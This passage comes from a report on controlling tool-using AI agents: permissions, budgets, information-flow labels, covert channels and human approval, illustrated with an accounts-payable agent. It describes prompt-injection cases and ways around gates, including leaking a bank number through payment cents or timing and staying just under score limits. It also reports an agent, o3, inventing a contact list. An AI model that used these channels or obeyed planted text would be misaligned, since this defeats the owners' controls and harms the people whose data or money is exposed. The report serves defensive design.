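If the policy writer omits permission to email the supplier and the agent needs it, the agent has to wait for approval or leave the invoice unfinished. This mistake wastes time, but someone will probably notice it. An initial policy that is too broad is harder to detect, because the solver compares each policy only with the one before. If the initial policy lets the agent pay any account, for example, the solver will not flag a payment to a fraudster, because the payment requires no new permission. A person could catch the mistake by reviewing the initial policy, but would have to do so for every task.

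*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results may also lead Progent's policy writer to loosen the rules later. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks of this kind, including planted text that told the policy writer to allow every tool. With automatic approval, the attacks succeeded only slightly more often than before. Most of the failures on Agent Security Bench instead occurred because the policy writer allowed the attacker's tools, whose names and descriptions were very similar to those of the tools the task needed. Handwritten rules blocked all of these attacks.

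Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that misuse a permission the task requires, such as persuading a purchasing agent to prefer the attacker's product among several acceptable ones. Attacks of this kind also got past Alhindi's kernel.

The company should also count the legitimate work that a policy blocks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate authorization systems, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. A system that stops 99% of attacks may be a poor choice for the accounts department if it also blocks a fifth of genuine payments.

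### Permissions on request

A company can let an agent request permissions as it works and withdraw them soon afterwards, so that the company doesn't have to predict everything a task will need. If permissions aren't withdrawn, the agent accumulates ones it no longer has a reason to hold, which *Lingering Authority* (2026) calls "lingering authority". In the paper's example, a coding agent changing a time limit in one file finds that it must also change a second file. A gate called PORTICO grants access to the second file for that stage of the work and then removes it. The agent can request only access that the task's rules already list, so it cannot gain access to an unrelated file by arguing for it.

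The accounts-payable agent could work the same way. It would request permission to pay only after comparing an invoice with the goods receipt, and the permission would expire after one payment or ten minutes. If a fraudster's text reached the agent while it was reading the next invoice, the agent would not already have permission to pay.

This method works best if agents ask for as little authority as possible, but many do not. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 models in 544 situations where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the models chose a more powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

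Sometimes no single permission is the smallest that will do the job. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft offer to outside software. A program that needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can use either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and lets the program change data, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither permission includes everything the other allows, so the better choice depends on whether the company worries more about damage or about leaks.

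Xu generated tasks from Microsoft's and Google's own lists of operations. About 30% to 33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft's business products, had more than one smallest set of permissions, compared with 3% of the tasks for Google's services. These figures don't measure how often a working agent would meet such tasks, because nobody knows how often real agents face each task.

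Microsoft's risk ratings often aren't enough to choose between permissions. For example, two permissions both let a program list and create certain access grants, and both have Microsoft's highest rating of 4, but one allows 355 operations and the other 11. Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists of sufficient permissions. They picked one of the smallest sets 99% of the time, but in 22% of cases another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which included the number of operations and how many could change data. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request, which would let that person choose which kind of risk to accept.

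### Budgets

A budget limits how much an agent can do with its permissions. The daily cap on the euro account is a budget of both money and actions. To set it, the company needs to know only roughly how many invoices will arrive and how large they will be, not which ones. It could set similar budgets for emails sent or records read.

Budgets can also cover permissions themselves. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed giving intelligence staff a supply of risk tokens to spend on access to secret documents. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* adapts the idea to agents. Each extra permission uses up part of an agent's budget by the minute, and permission to change something uses more than permission to read it. The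 rate also rises with repeated requests, and as the agent gets closer to a combination of permissions that the company forbids. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all its extra permissions.

The total extra permission, measured as power multiplied by time, then has a fixed limit whatever the agent does. In the paper's example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute, so the limit over an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units unless the owner approves more. Reading one project uses at least 1 unit a minute and changing it uses at least 3, so the agent could hold at most 15 read permissions or 5 write permissions for the whole hour.

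The paper illustrates the scheme with a simulated attack in which planted text tells a coding agent to collect private projects and publish them. The agent gains access to eight projects before the budget stops it, and holds each for 11 to 18 minutes. A fixed rule prevents publication by forbidding an agent that has read both untrusted text and private data from posting publicly. The budget alone would leave enough time to publish, since copying a file takes seconds. Irreversible actions therefore need a ban or separate approval as well as a budget. An attacker can also use up the budget to stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

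Nobody has yet tested whether agents would economise if they could see these prices. An agent has no salary or career to protect, so it may have little reason to save its budget. The 900-unit limit holds either way, as long as every permission goes through the accounting system.

### Grading actions by risk

A company also has to decide which permitted actions an agent may take on its own. IMDA lists several risk factors besides the agent's range of action and autonomy. A failure does more harm when the work tolerates little error, the agent handles sensitive data, or people cannot undo its actions. Failure is more likely when tasks are complex or several agents interact. Access to outside systems affects both harm and likelihood, because an agent can leak data to those systems and read text planted in them.

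It helps to grade kinds of action instead of individual tools. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee point out that several search tools may do the same thing, while a single GitHub tool can both read and change code. Rules for each tool would soon be inconsistent and out of date. A rule about payments would still apply if the manufacturer changed banks.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a business automation company, graded its own IT support requests before handing them to an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

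| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about progress | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases of new software | Nothing |

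The agent could therefore do most of the work without touching the most dangerous part. Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rates, so it does not show whether the company set the right limits on the agent's authority.

Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, which looks doubtful. An impostor who obtains a new password can copy confidential files before anyone resets it again, and the fortnightly review would come too late. Whether an action is reversible depends both on whether the company can restore the old setting and on what someone else can do before it does.

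A grade also has to apply to what the agent does. The Dayos agent reads each request and judges its urgency and complexity. If it mistook a security change for a routine access request, it might make the change without approval, when it should not make such changes at all. A gate can prevent this by grading the proposed operation, however the request is worded. In the accounts department, searching records might need no approval, payments to registered suppliers might need approval above a certain amount, and the gate could refuse every change to bank details.

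### Delegation

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. If a clerk may approve payments of up to $5,000, an agent working for her should not be able to pay the $22,800 pump invoice. Otherwise, she could exceed her limit by asking the agent to pay.

An agent that serves several people makes this harder. If the clerk and the finance director share an agent that has both their permissions, the clerk could use the director's permissions through it, much as Tymshare's customer used the compiler's. To prevent this, the gate has to check whom the agent is working for on each request and apply that person's limits.

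Agents also pass work to other agents, called sub-agents. A sub-agent should have no more permissions than its parent, and usually far fewer. If *H*, *A* and *S* are the permissions of the person, the agent and the sub-agent, then *S* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *H* should hold. The accounts-payable agent might create one sub-agent to read supplier emails and another to make payments. The one that reads emails is the most exposed to planted text and doesn't need permission to make payments. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) finds that current coding agents cannot give their sub-agents different authority if a single policy covers the whole task.

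When a permission has an amount attached, comparing lists of permissions is not enough, because several sub-agents could each spend up to their parent's daily cap and together exceed it. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, sub-agents draw on their parent's budget, so creating more of them does not increase the total they can spend. They also inherit the record of what their parent has read, so an agent that has seen private data cannot get round the ban on public posting by asking a sub-agent to post.

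### Agent identity

To apply these limits, the bank and the company's other systems must be able to identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically. The company should link that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keep all agent identities in one central system. Its records should also show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user.

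Login systems typically assume a single individual whose permissions are set in advance, according to IMDA. Most were not built for agents that pass tasks to other agents. OAuth, a widely used login standard, lets a person give one program limited access to their account on another service without revealing their password. This works well when a clerk connects one program to the bank. But if the program is an agent that hands a payment to a sub-agent, which hands it to another, the bank may see only that the clerk gave access that morning, not which agent sent the request or whether the others had the right to pass the job on.

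IMDA advises that authorisations should generally expire and that agents should not be able to transfer them. A parent agent would then have to obtain a new, narrower authorisation for each sub-agent instead of lending its own. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, now includes a version of OAuth, but IMDA still sees gaps in how login systems handle changing permissions and chains of agents.

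*Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes adding a record of delegations to companies' existing access rules. The record lists which users have authorised which agents and on what terms, and a planning agent can add narrower delegations for its sub-agents. The system checks this record every time an agent requests access. If a manufacturer withdrew a clerk's authorisation, the next request from any agent that depended on it would fail, however many other agents stood between that agent and the clerk.

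## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

An agent can do harm by combining steps that are harmless separately. The accounts-payable agent is allowed to read the supplier register, because it has to look up suppliers, and to send email, because it has to request corrected invoices. Suppose it opens a self-employed plumber's entry, which includes his bank details, and then emails the pump supplier. If the email includes the plumber's details, the company has leaked them, even though the agent had permission for both steps.

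A gate that ignores earlier steps can't prevent this leak without also blocking ordinary work. It can block all email, but then the agent can't ask for a corrected invoice, or it can block all access to the register, but then the agent can't look up a supplier. If it blocks neither, it has to allow both steps in either order. Searching each email for account numbers would help, but could miss a number written out in words. A rule that depends on earlier steps can be more precise. For example, it could allow the agent to email anyone until it reads bank details, and only addresses inside the company after that.

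### Scoring each step against the path

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for such rules. Before each action, a gate evaluates every rule as a function of four inputs:

| Input | In the example |
|---|---|
| The agent | The accounts-payable agent, its owner and its registered purpose |
| The path so far | It has read an invoice, an order and the plumber's register entry |
| The proposed action | Send an email to the pump supplier |
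| Shared records | What the company's other agents have read and done |

The function returns a score from 0 to 1, meant to be the probability that the action would break the rule. An ordinary permission is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1.

The same inputs must always produce the same score, so that an auditor can later work out why the gate allowed an action. A language model that assigns the score might not meet this condition. The gate can keep a few running values, such as the number of steps so far and the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, instead of rereading the whole path at every step.

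One of the example rules applies whenever an agent tries to send something outside the company. It divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data on the path by the top of the scale. If bank details rate 6 out of 10, the email to the pump supplier scores 0.6. Another rule gives a higher score the longer the path becomes, so an agent on step 20 of a permitted 100 scores 0.2. The combined score is 1 minus the product of (1 minus each score):

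1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

The company chooses what happens at each level. It might let an action through below 0.3 and refuse it above 0.9. In between, the gate could pause the agent and, for instance, ask a person for approval.

Reading 0.68 as the probability of breaking at least one rule assumes that the two violations are independent. If the agent could break the second rule only when it also broke the first, the probability would be 0.6. If it could never break both at once, the probability would be 0.8. In this example the scores aren't probabilities, since an agent on step 20 has certainly not broken a limit of 100 steps.

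Several low scores can also combine into a high one. Twenty rules that each score an action at 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, so the gate might stop an action that no single rule would stop. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend running each new rule for a while in a mode that only records what it would have done.

Their paper reports no experiment. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a product along these lines, but the product's scores currently show how serious a concern is, not how probable a violation is. Estimating that probability would require a large collection of agent records with the real violations marked, and none exists yet. Until one does, companies can rely more on yes-or-no rules, which make up most of the paper's examples.

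Even yes-or-no rules need careful wording. One example rule allows an agent to read personal data only if a privacy check appears earlier on its path. As written, a single check at the start would cover everything the agent read for the rest of the task. The paper's proposed company-wide budget for violations has a similar gap, because it counts each task by the score of its last step. An agent that emailed the plumber's details and then saved a harmless note would finish with a low score.

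The framework also assumes that agents don't plan ways around the gate. Kaptein and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. An agent that remembered earlier tasks and could see its own scores might learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score just below the limit.

### What a gate can guarantee by stopping an agent

A gate that can only stop an agent can't enforce every rule, however good its records are. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program just before a violation.

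In his worked example, which is close to the plumber's case, a program must not send anything after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It starts in a state that allows everything. When the program first reads a file, the monitor moves permanently to a second state that allows everything except sending.

Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules that some bad thing never happens. The monitor has to decide from the steps so far, so every violation must become irreversible at some step, whatever the program does next. For example, "the agent never pays an unregistered account" is broken as soon as the agent makes such a payment. The monitor can't enforce "the agent eventually pays every supplier", because however long a supplier has waited, the agent might still pay later, and halting the agent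 would guarantee that it never does.

When a rule has a deadline, such as paying within 30 days, anyone can tell on day 31 whether the agent has broken it. But a monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce the deadline, because halting the agent doesn't send the money. Schneider notes that such a monitor can't enforce some safety properties. A monitor that can also act, for instance by sending the payment itself on day 30, can enforce more rules, but then somebody has to make sure that its actions are correct.

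Other rules depend on future events, which forces the monitor to be stricter than its owner would like. Suppose the manufacturer wants to pay only for goods that it eventually receives. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't check whether the goods will arrive later, so it has to require that they have already arrived, as three-way matching does. This protects the manufacturer from suppliers who never deliver, but it also means the manufacturer can't pay in advance to get a discount.

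A monitor can generally enforce rules based on the agent's earlier actions by halting the agent. Basin (2012) gives history-based access rules as an example of the class that Schneider identified. Rules against revealing information are harder to enforce. Suppose the agent writes to the pump supplier, "We will pay on Friday." If it would have written "Thursday" had the company's bank balance been higher, the message reveals something about the balance. A monitor can't detect this from the message alone, because it depends on what the agent would have written in other circumstances. The monitor again has to enforce a stricter rule, such as no email to outsiders after the agent has read the balance. That rule also blocks messages that reveal nothing about the balance.

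### Labels that follow the data

Blocking all email after a sensitive read is a blunt rule, and labels can make it more precise. The company labels each piece of data when it enters the system, and anything made from that data inherits the label. An email that a program composes from the plumber's record is labelled "bank details", while one composed from a purchase order is not. The gate can then check the email's labels rather than whether the agent has ever opened the register.

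This works well in ordinary programs, where a developer can see which inputs go into which output. A language model is harder to trace, because any text in its context may affect anything it writes. The cautious assumption is that each output depends on everything the model has read in that session. An email to the pump supplier then carries the plumber's label even if it doesn't mention him.

Labels can record who may see a piece of data and whether an outsider could have written it. The company wants to keep private data from reaching outsiders, and to keep outsiders' text from controlling what the agent does. For example, an invoice from a stranger contains nothing secret, but its text should not determine where the agent sends a payment.

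### Conflicts of interest

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned a rule from the financial industry, that an analyst who knows one company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor, into a precise model. The model groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may open the files of at most one company in each class.

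Suppose a firm holds files on a bank and two oil companies. A new analyst may open any of them, but once she opens one oil company's files, she may no longer open the other's. She may still open the bank's. No fixed list of permissions can express this rule, because what she may open depends on what she has already opened. The manufacturer could use the same rule for an agent that helps with purchasing. Once the agent had read one pump maker's confidential quotation, it could not open a rival's.

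The reading rule doesn't stop confidential information from leaking through shared files. One analyst may read about oil company A and the bank, and another about oil company B and the bank. If the first copies oil company A's plans into the bank's file, the second can read them there, although both have obeyed the rule. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that an analyst may write to a company's file only if she can't read confidential data about any other company.

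That rule closes the gap but prevents much normal work. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, points out that it lets a user write to only one object, and only early on. His version allows more writing and adds new conflicts of interest as information moves. In the example, once oil company A's plans had reached the bank's file, anyone who had read about oil company B would be barred from that file.

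Brewer and Nash also showed that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, so covering five car makers takes at least five people. Employing that many people is expensive, but the manufacturer can easily start a fresh copy of its agent for each pump maker. However, the rule has to cover the people as well as the agents. Otherwise, as Brewer and Nash observe, someone could get round it by opening each competitor's files with a different program. Separate copies of an agent also give little protection if they share a memory, or if one buyer reads all their reports and passes the information on.

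### A test of labels on agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests SEAgent, a system that combines labels with rules about paths. It uses mandatory access control, in which an outside authority sets rules that programs can't change. Each tool has labels for what it acts on; whether it reads, writes or runs something; how much harm it could do; whether its results are personal; and whether they may contain text from outsiders.

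As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools, databases and agents have passed information to which others. Before each tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden routes. One rule blocks the email tool if information could have reached it from any tool that returns highly sensitive personal data, however many steps lie between them. If the register were labelled correctly, this rule would stop the agent from emailing the plumber's bank details.

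The researchers measured protection on the AgentDojo prompt injection test, and ordinary work on API-Bank, a set of tasks without attacks.

| | No protection | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 39.14% | 0% |
| Correct tool use in API-Bank, one tool | 70.33% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool use in API-Bank, two tools | 79.27% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool use in API-Bank, three or more tools | 63.43% | 67.91% |

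SEAgent raised no false alarms on API-Bank tasks with one or two tools, and false alarms on 5.13% of those with three or more. These are good results, but false alarms and attacks were measured on different tests, so the results don't show how much legitimate AgentDojo work the same rules would have blocked.

This could be a problem for the accounts-payable agent. Another of the rules blocks any tool that makes a change of moderate or high sensitivity if unchecked text from outside could have influenced it. The agent reads a supplier's email before nearly every payment, so this rule would probably stop it from paying anyone. The company could write exceptions, such as one for payments to registered accounts, but the published figures don't cover them.

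There were only two false alarms, both when the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could plant instructions there that the rule would no longer catch.

The perfect score on AgentDojo also depends on accurate labels. A language model proposed them and people corrected its mistakes. A company with hundreds of tools would have to do the same, and repeat it whenever a tool changed. If someone forgot to label the supplier register as personal, the agent could send out the plumber's details without triggering any rule. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder advised refusing anything not expressly permitted.

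The evidence for teams of agents is weaker. In one demonstration, a malicious web search agent asks a smart lock agent to unlock the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the graph shows a route through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, and a rule blocks that route. The researchers ran the larger test with several agents using simulated tools, without labels or enforcement. They measured speed and completed tasks but did not measure protection.

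### When labels block all work

Labels accumulate, a problem that security researchers call label creep. After the accounts-payable agent reads its first supplier email of the day, everything it produces carries the label "influenced by outsiders", so it can't make payments. After it opens the register, everything also carries the label "bank details", so it can't write to suppliers either, and by mid-morning it can do almost none of its job.

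The simplest remedy is to start again often. SEAgent clears both the agent's working memory and the graph after each round of conversation. Ji and colleagues explain that if it kept the graph, a web search in one round would cause a false alarm when the user asked for a photo in the next. If it kept only the agent's memory, planted text such as an instruction to grant access "on next request" would survive, but the graph would no longer show where it came from. When a later round needs earlier information, SEAgent restores the relevant entries and their place in the graph. The manufacturer could similarly start a new session for each invoice.

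Another remedy keeps sensitive data away from the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, describes agents that work with placeholders. The accounts-payable agent would write an email with a placeholder where the account number belongs. A separate program would fill in the number only if the recipient is allowed to see it. Since the model never reads the number, its other messages don't need the label.

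A company can also remove a label after a check. Brewer and Nash let analysts share data about competitors once someone has disguised which company it came from. The disguise works only if there is data on enough companies. If there are only two oil companies, an analyst who knows one will easily recognise the other.

The check on an agent's action can apply to one detail at a time. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that tracks what influenced the decision to make a request and what influenced each field in it. An outsider's text can supply a field only after trusted software has checked the value and released it for that field. For example, a program could take the order number from a supplier's email, confirm that the order is open, and release the number for the "order" field of a payment. The same email could not supply the payee or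 a manager's approval.

The gate has to track influence as well as copying. A payment request might contain only names from the company's own trusted lists, but planted text might have led the model to choose one name over another. The name field would then count as influenced by an outsider.

Rules about the order of steps can't replace checks on the values used in those steps. Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL, a design in which one model plans all the steps from the user's request and never sees messages from outsiders. A homeowner asked the agent to let his daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. Text that an attacker had added to the message replaced her ID with the attacker's. The agent followed the planned steps exactly and gave the attacker access. A rule that refused all such requests would have kept the daughter out too, but a check could have compared the ID with a list of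 family members.

Santos-Grueiro tested the system on 400 coding tasks and saw no unauthorised field, effect or request get through. By the rule of three, the true rate on similar tasks could be up to about 0.75%. The agent safely completed 231 of the tasks (58%). The gate did not cause all the other failures, since a model can also produce a malformed request or write code that doesn't work.

### Hidden channels

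Labels follow data only along routes that somebody has thought of. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. Even if the program can't send messages, it can signal to its owner by opening and closing a file in a pattern, which another program detects by trying to open the same file. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer or, if its owner sees the customer's bill, hide information in the amount. Lampson used "covert channel" to mean a route that nobody designed for communication, such as the load on the computer.

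The accounts-payable agent has channels like these. Suppose someone plants text instructing the agent to reveal the plumber's ten-digit account number to the pump supplier, and the gate blocks any email containing the number. If the agent can choose the cents on each payment, it can send the number two digits at a time in five payments to the supplier. The gate can prevent this by requiring each payment to match the exact amount due.

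The agent could then send information through the timing of its payments. Choosing one of eight working hours for each payment conveys three bits. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, so twelve payments are enough to send one. The company could close this channel by having the gate release all payments at four o'clock. Lampson proposed a similar remedy, in which the operating system would make a program's visible behaviour follow a pattern chosen by the customer, even if this slowed the program down.

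Written messages give an agent many more ways to hide a signal, because it can do so through its choice of words. One control in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is to have separate software paraphrase each message before it is sent, which removes many hidden signals but not all. The report also warns developers against using the results of such monitoring to train agents, since training could reward the agents that hide their signals best.

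Closing every hidden channel would cost most accounts departments more than it saved. Data can leak through a hidden channel only if the agent can encode it and an outsider knows how to decode it, while a careless email can leak data without either. It makes sense to fix payment amounts and times, which is cheap, and to keep the most sensitive data away from any agent that deals with outsiders.

### Several agents that each obey their own limits

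Two agents can leak information together without either one breaking the rule. Suppose one agent reads the plumber's entry and saves a note in a shared folder. A second agent, which has never opened the register, reads the note and emails the pump supplier. Neither agent has sent outside email after opening the register, so a gate that checks each agent's path separately will allow every step. The two oil analysts used the bank's file in the same way. Alhindi used his map of his accounts-payable team to search for routes of this kind before any agent ran.

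For the gate to catch the leak while the agents are working, the label has to stay on the note when one agent passes it to the other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this taint tracing. The gate could also consult records that cover all the company's agents, which are the fourth input in Kaptein and colleagues' framework. These records have to be up to date, but in Kyvvu's product changes take a moment to reach every part of the system, so the gate may miss a violation when many agents act at the same time.

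Labels that show where something came from also help with honest mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't. A label showing that an agent had created the file without any source would have distinguished it from a real contact list.

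Messages between agents are easier to label and check if they follow a fixed form. Forms also leave less room than free text for planted instructions or stray bank details. But the companies using a form must agree on what each field means. In one of the report's examples, an order form for coffee gives a quantity of 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags for 7 March, but the supplier's agent records 18 crates for 3 July.

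A group of agents can break a limit without passing on any data. Suppose a company's agents share a fixed daily allowance for an outside service. Each uses the service whenever it helps with a task, and none does anything forbidden. By midday they have used up the allowance, and all of them stop, including those that used very little.

Giving each of five agents a fifth of the allowance would prevent this, though an idle agent's share would go to waste. The gate could instead keep a single count, as with the budget that sub-agents share with their parent, and slow all the agents down as the total approaches the limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends such automatic "circuit breakers", and recommends keeping their exact trigger points secret from the agents so that the agents can't exploit them. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice against relying on secrets still applies,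 so the company should set trigger points that would protect the allowance even if an agent worked them out.

Agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so the company has to test the whole team. The report suggests starting with a few agents in a sandbox and running them for many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. Testers can then remove an agent, delay a reply or corrupt a message to see whether the other agents contain the damage or spread it. This testing takes a lot of resources, because the number of possible situations grows rapidly with each added agent.

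The manufacturer controls only its own systems. Once its agent sends a confidential drawing to the pump supplier's agent, the drawing's label has no effect unless the supplier's systems recognise it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore proposes that companies whose agents deal with each other agree on common identities, signed logs and shared monitoring. It presents these controls as options and does not measure how well they work.

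Shared monitoring is most useful for harm that no participant can detect alone. The report cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software, which was simpler than today's agents. In markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs could not communicate. Each could instead learn that its rivals matched price cuts and followed price rises. A gate at any one station would have approved every change, because a station is free to set its own prices. Only someone who can see all the prices, such as a marketplace operator or a competition authority, can detect the pattern.

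## Human approval, stopping and undoing

A payment can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. If the warehouse records 40 pumps when only 38 arrived, the payment gate will let the agent pay for all 40. The manufacturer can have a person check payments before they go out, or let them go out and rely on stopping the agent and reversing its mistakes. Reviewers have limited time and some actions can't be reversed, so most companies will need both.

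### One approval, from request to payment

Suppose the manufacturer requires a clerk's approval for any payment over $5,000, and for any payment to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past 30 days. When the agent requests a payment of $22,800 for the 38 pumps, the gate holds the request and puts it in the clerk's queue. The gate has to apply this rule, because an agent that decides when to request approval can skip it.

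The clerk should see the supplier's name and account, the amount, the order for 40 pumps, the receipt for 38, and the date of the last change to the bank details. These facts should come directly from the company's records, because the agent's summary could omit something important, like the pending lawsuit in Forrester's example. The clerk also needs a way to ask for more information, or she will have to guess about doubtful requests.

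Her approval should authorise one payment of $22,800 to that account and nothing else. The gate can store a digital fingerprint of the request and block the payment if any detail has changed since she saw it. Just before paying, it should check the goods receipt again in case the warehouse has corrected it. The approval should expire after one use, or after a few hours if unused.

If nobody answers a request to approve a transfer of money, the transfer should not go ahead. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar default. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, when a script runs Claude Code without setting a permission mode, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has already allowed that action, for example with a rule.

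IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. A person can approve every action, approve significant steps while working alongside the agent, approve only critical steps, or just observe and perhaps audit the work later. The $5,000 rule belongs to the third level.

### The load on reviewers

If a company's agents make 1,000 requests a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take more than 33 hours, which is full-time work for at least four people. The manufacturer has only 200 invoices a day, but reviewing them all would still take a clerk six hours and 40 minutes, most of her working day. If only 20 payments a day need approval, she can spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours.

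Delays grow quickly when a reviewer is almost fully occupied. Suppose she can handle 30 requests an hour on average. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 10 minutes when 25 arrive each hour, and 58 minutes when 29 arrive. Suppliers and colleagues will then press her to hurry, and the easiest way for her to do so is to decide on requests without reading them.

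### How carefully people review

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how many dangerous requests people miss, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

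Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, although they didn't know what was being evaluated.

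Anthropic also tested the same commands on its "auto mode", in which an automated classifier approves or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). People had caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring approval from both people and the classifier would have blocked only 943. Anthropic reported these figures while arguing for making auto mode the default. The classifier is a behavioural control that can fail too, and even after improvements it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research designed to defeat it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

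Besides fatigue, another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

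Many people also avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. Nearly half of the command-line version's active users had written standing rules to allow some commands. Most of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

People take larger decisions more seriously, or at least disagree more often. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some users probably just preferred another approach, but a few substantial decisions seem to get more attention than hundreds of small ones. The accounts department could have the agent present the day's payments as one list, with unusual ones at the top. The gate would still have to check each payment against the approved list.

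### Checking the reviewers

IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. A low override rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. Response times can help show which, since a clerk who approves 300 payments in a row at four seconds each cannot have compared them with the goods receipts.

The company can tell these apart by planting errors. It could add 20 false requests a month to the queue, such as an invoice for goods that never arrived, and have the gate block them whatever the clerk decides. If she catches 17, her measured detection rate is 85%, though with so few tests the true rate could be from about 62% to 97%. A company can also ask a reviewer to work out the correct amount before she sees the agent's proposal, which reduces automation bias but takes longer.

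### How many companies have dropped sign-off

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

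The security company Illumio published the survey, which covered ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio sells software for containing intruders inside a network, so it benefits if companies worry about this. The answers reflect what managers believe about their systems, and nobody checked whether they were right.

Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they chose their two main controls, only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least chosen option. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara says companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but they rarely do.

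### Stopping an agent

Suppose a clerk notices that the agent has started paying invoices twice. She should first have the gate withdraw the agent's permission to pay, which takes effect whatever the agent is doing. Someone can then halt the program. Halting it first is riskier, because the harness may restart it or another copy may pick up the same work. Someone also has to cancel any payments the agent has scheduled at the bank.

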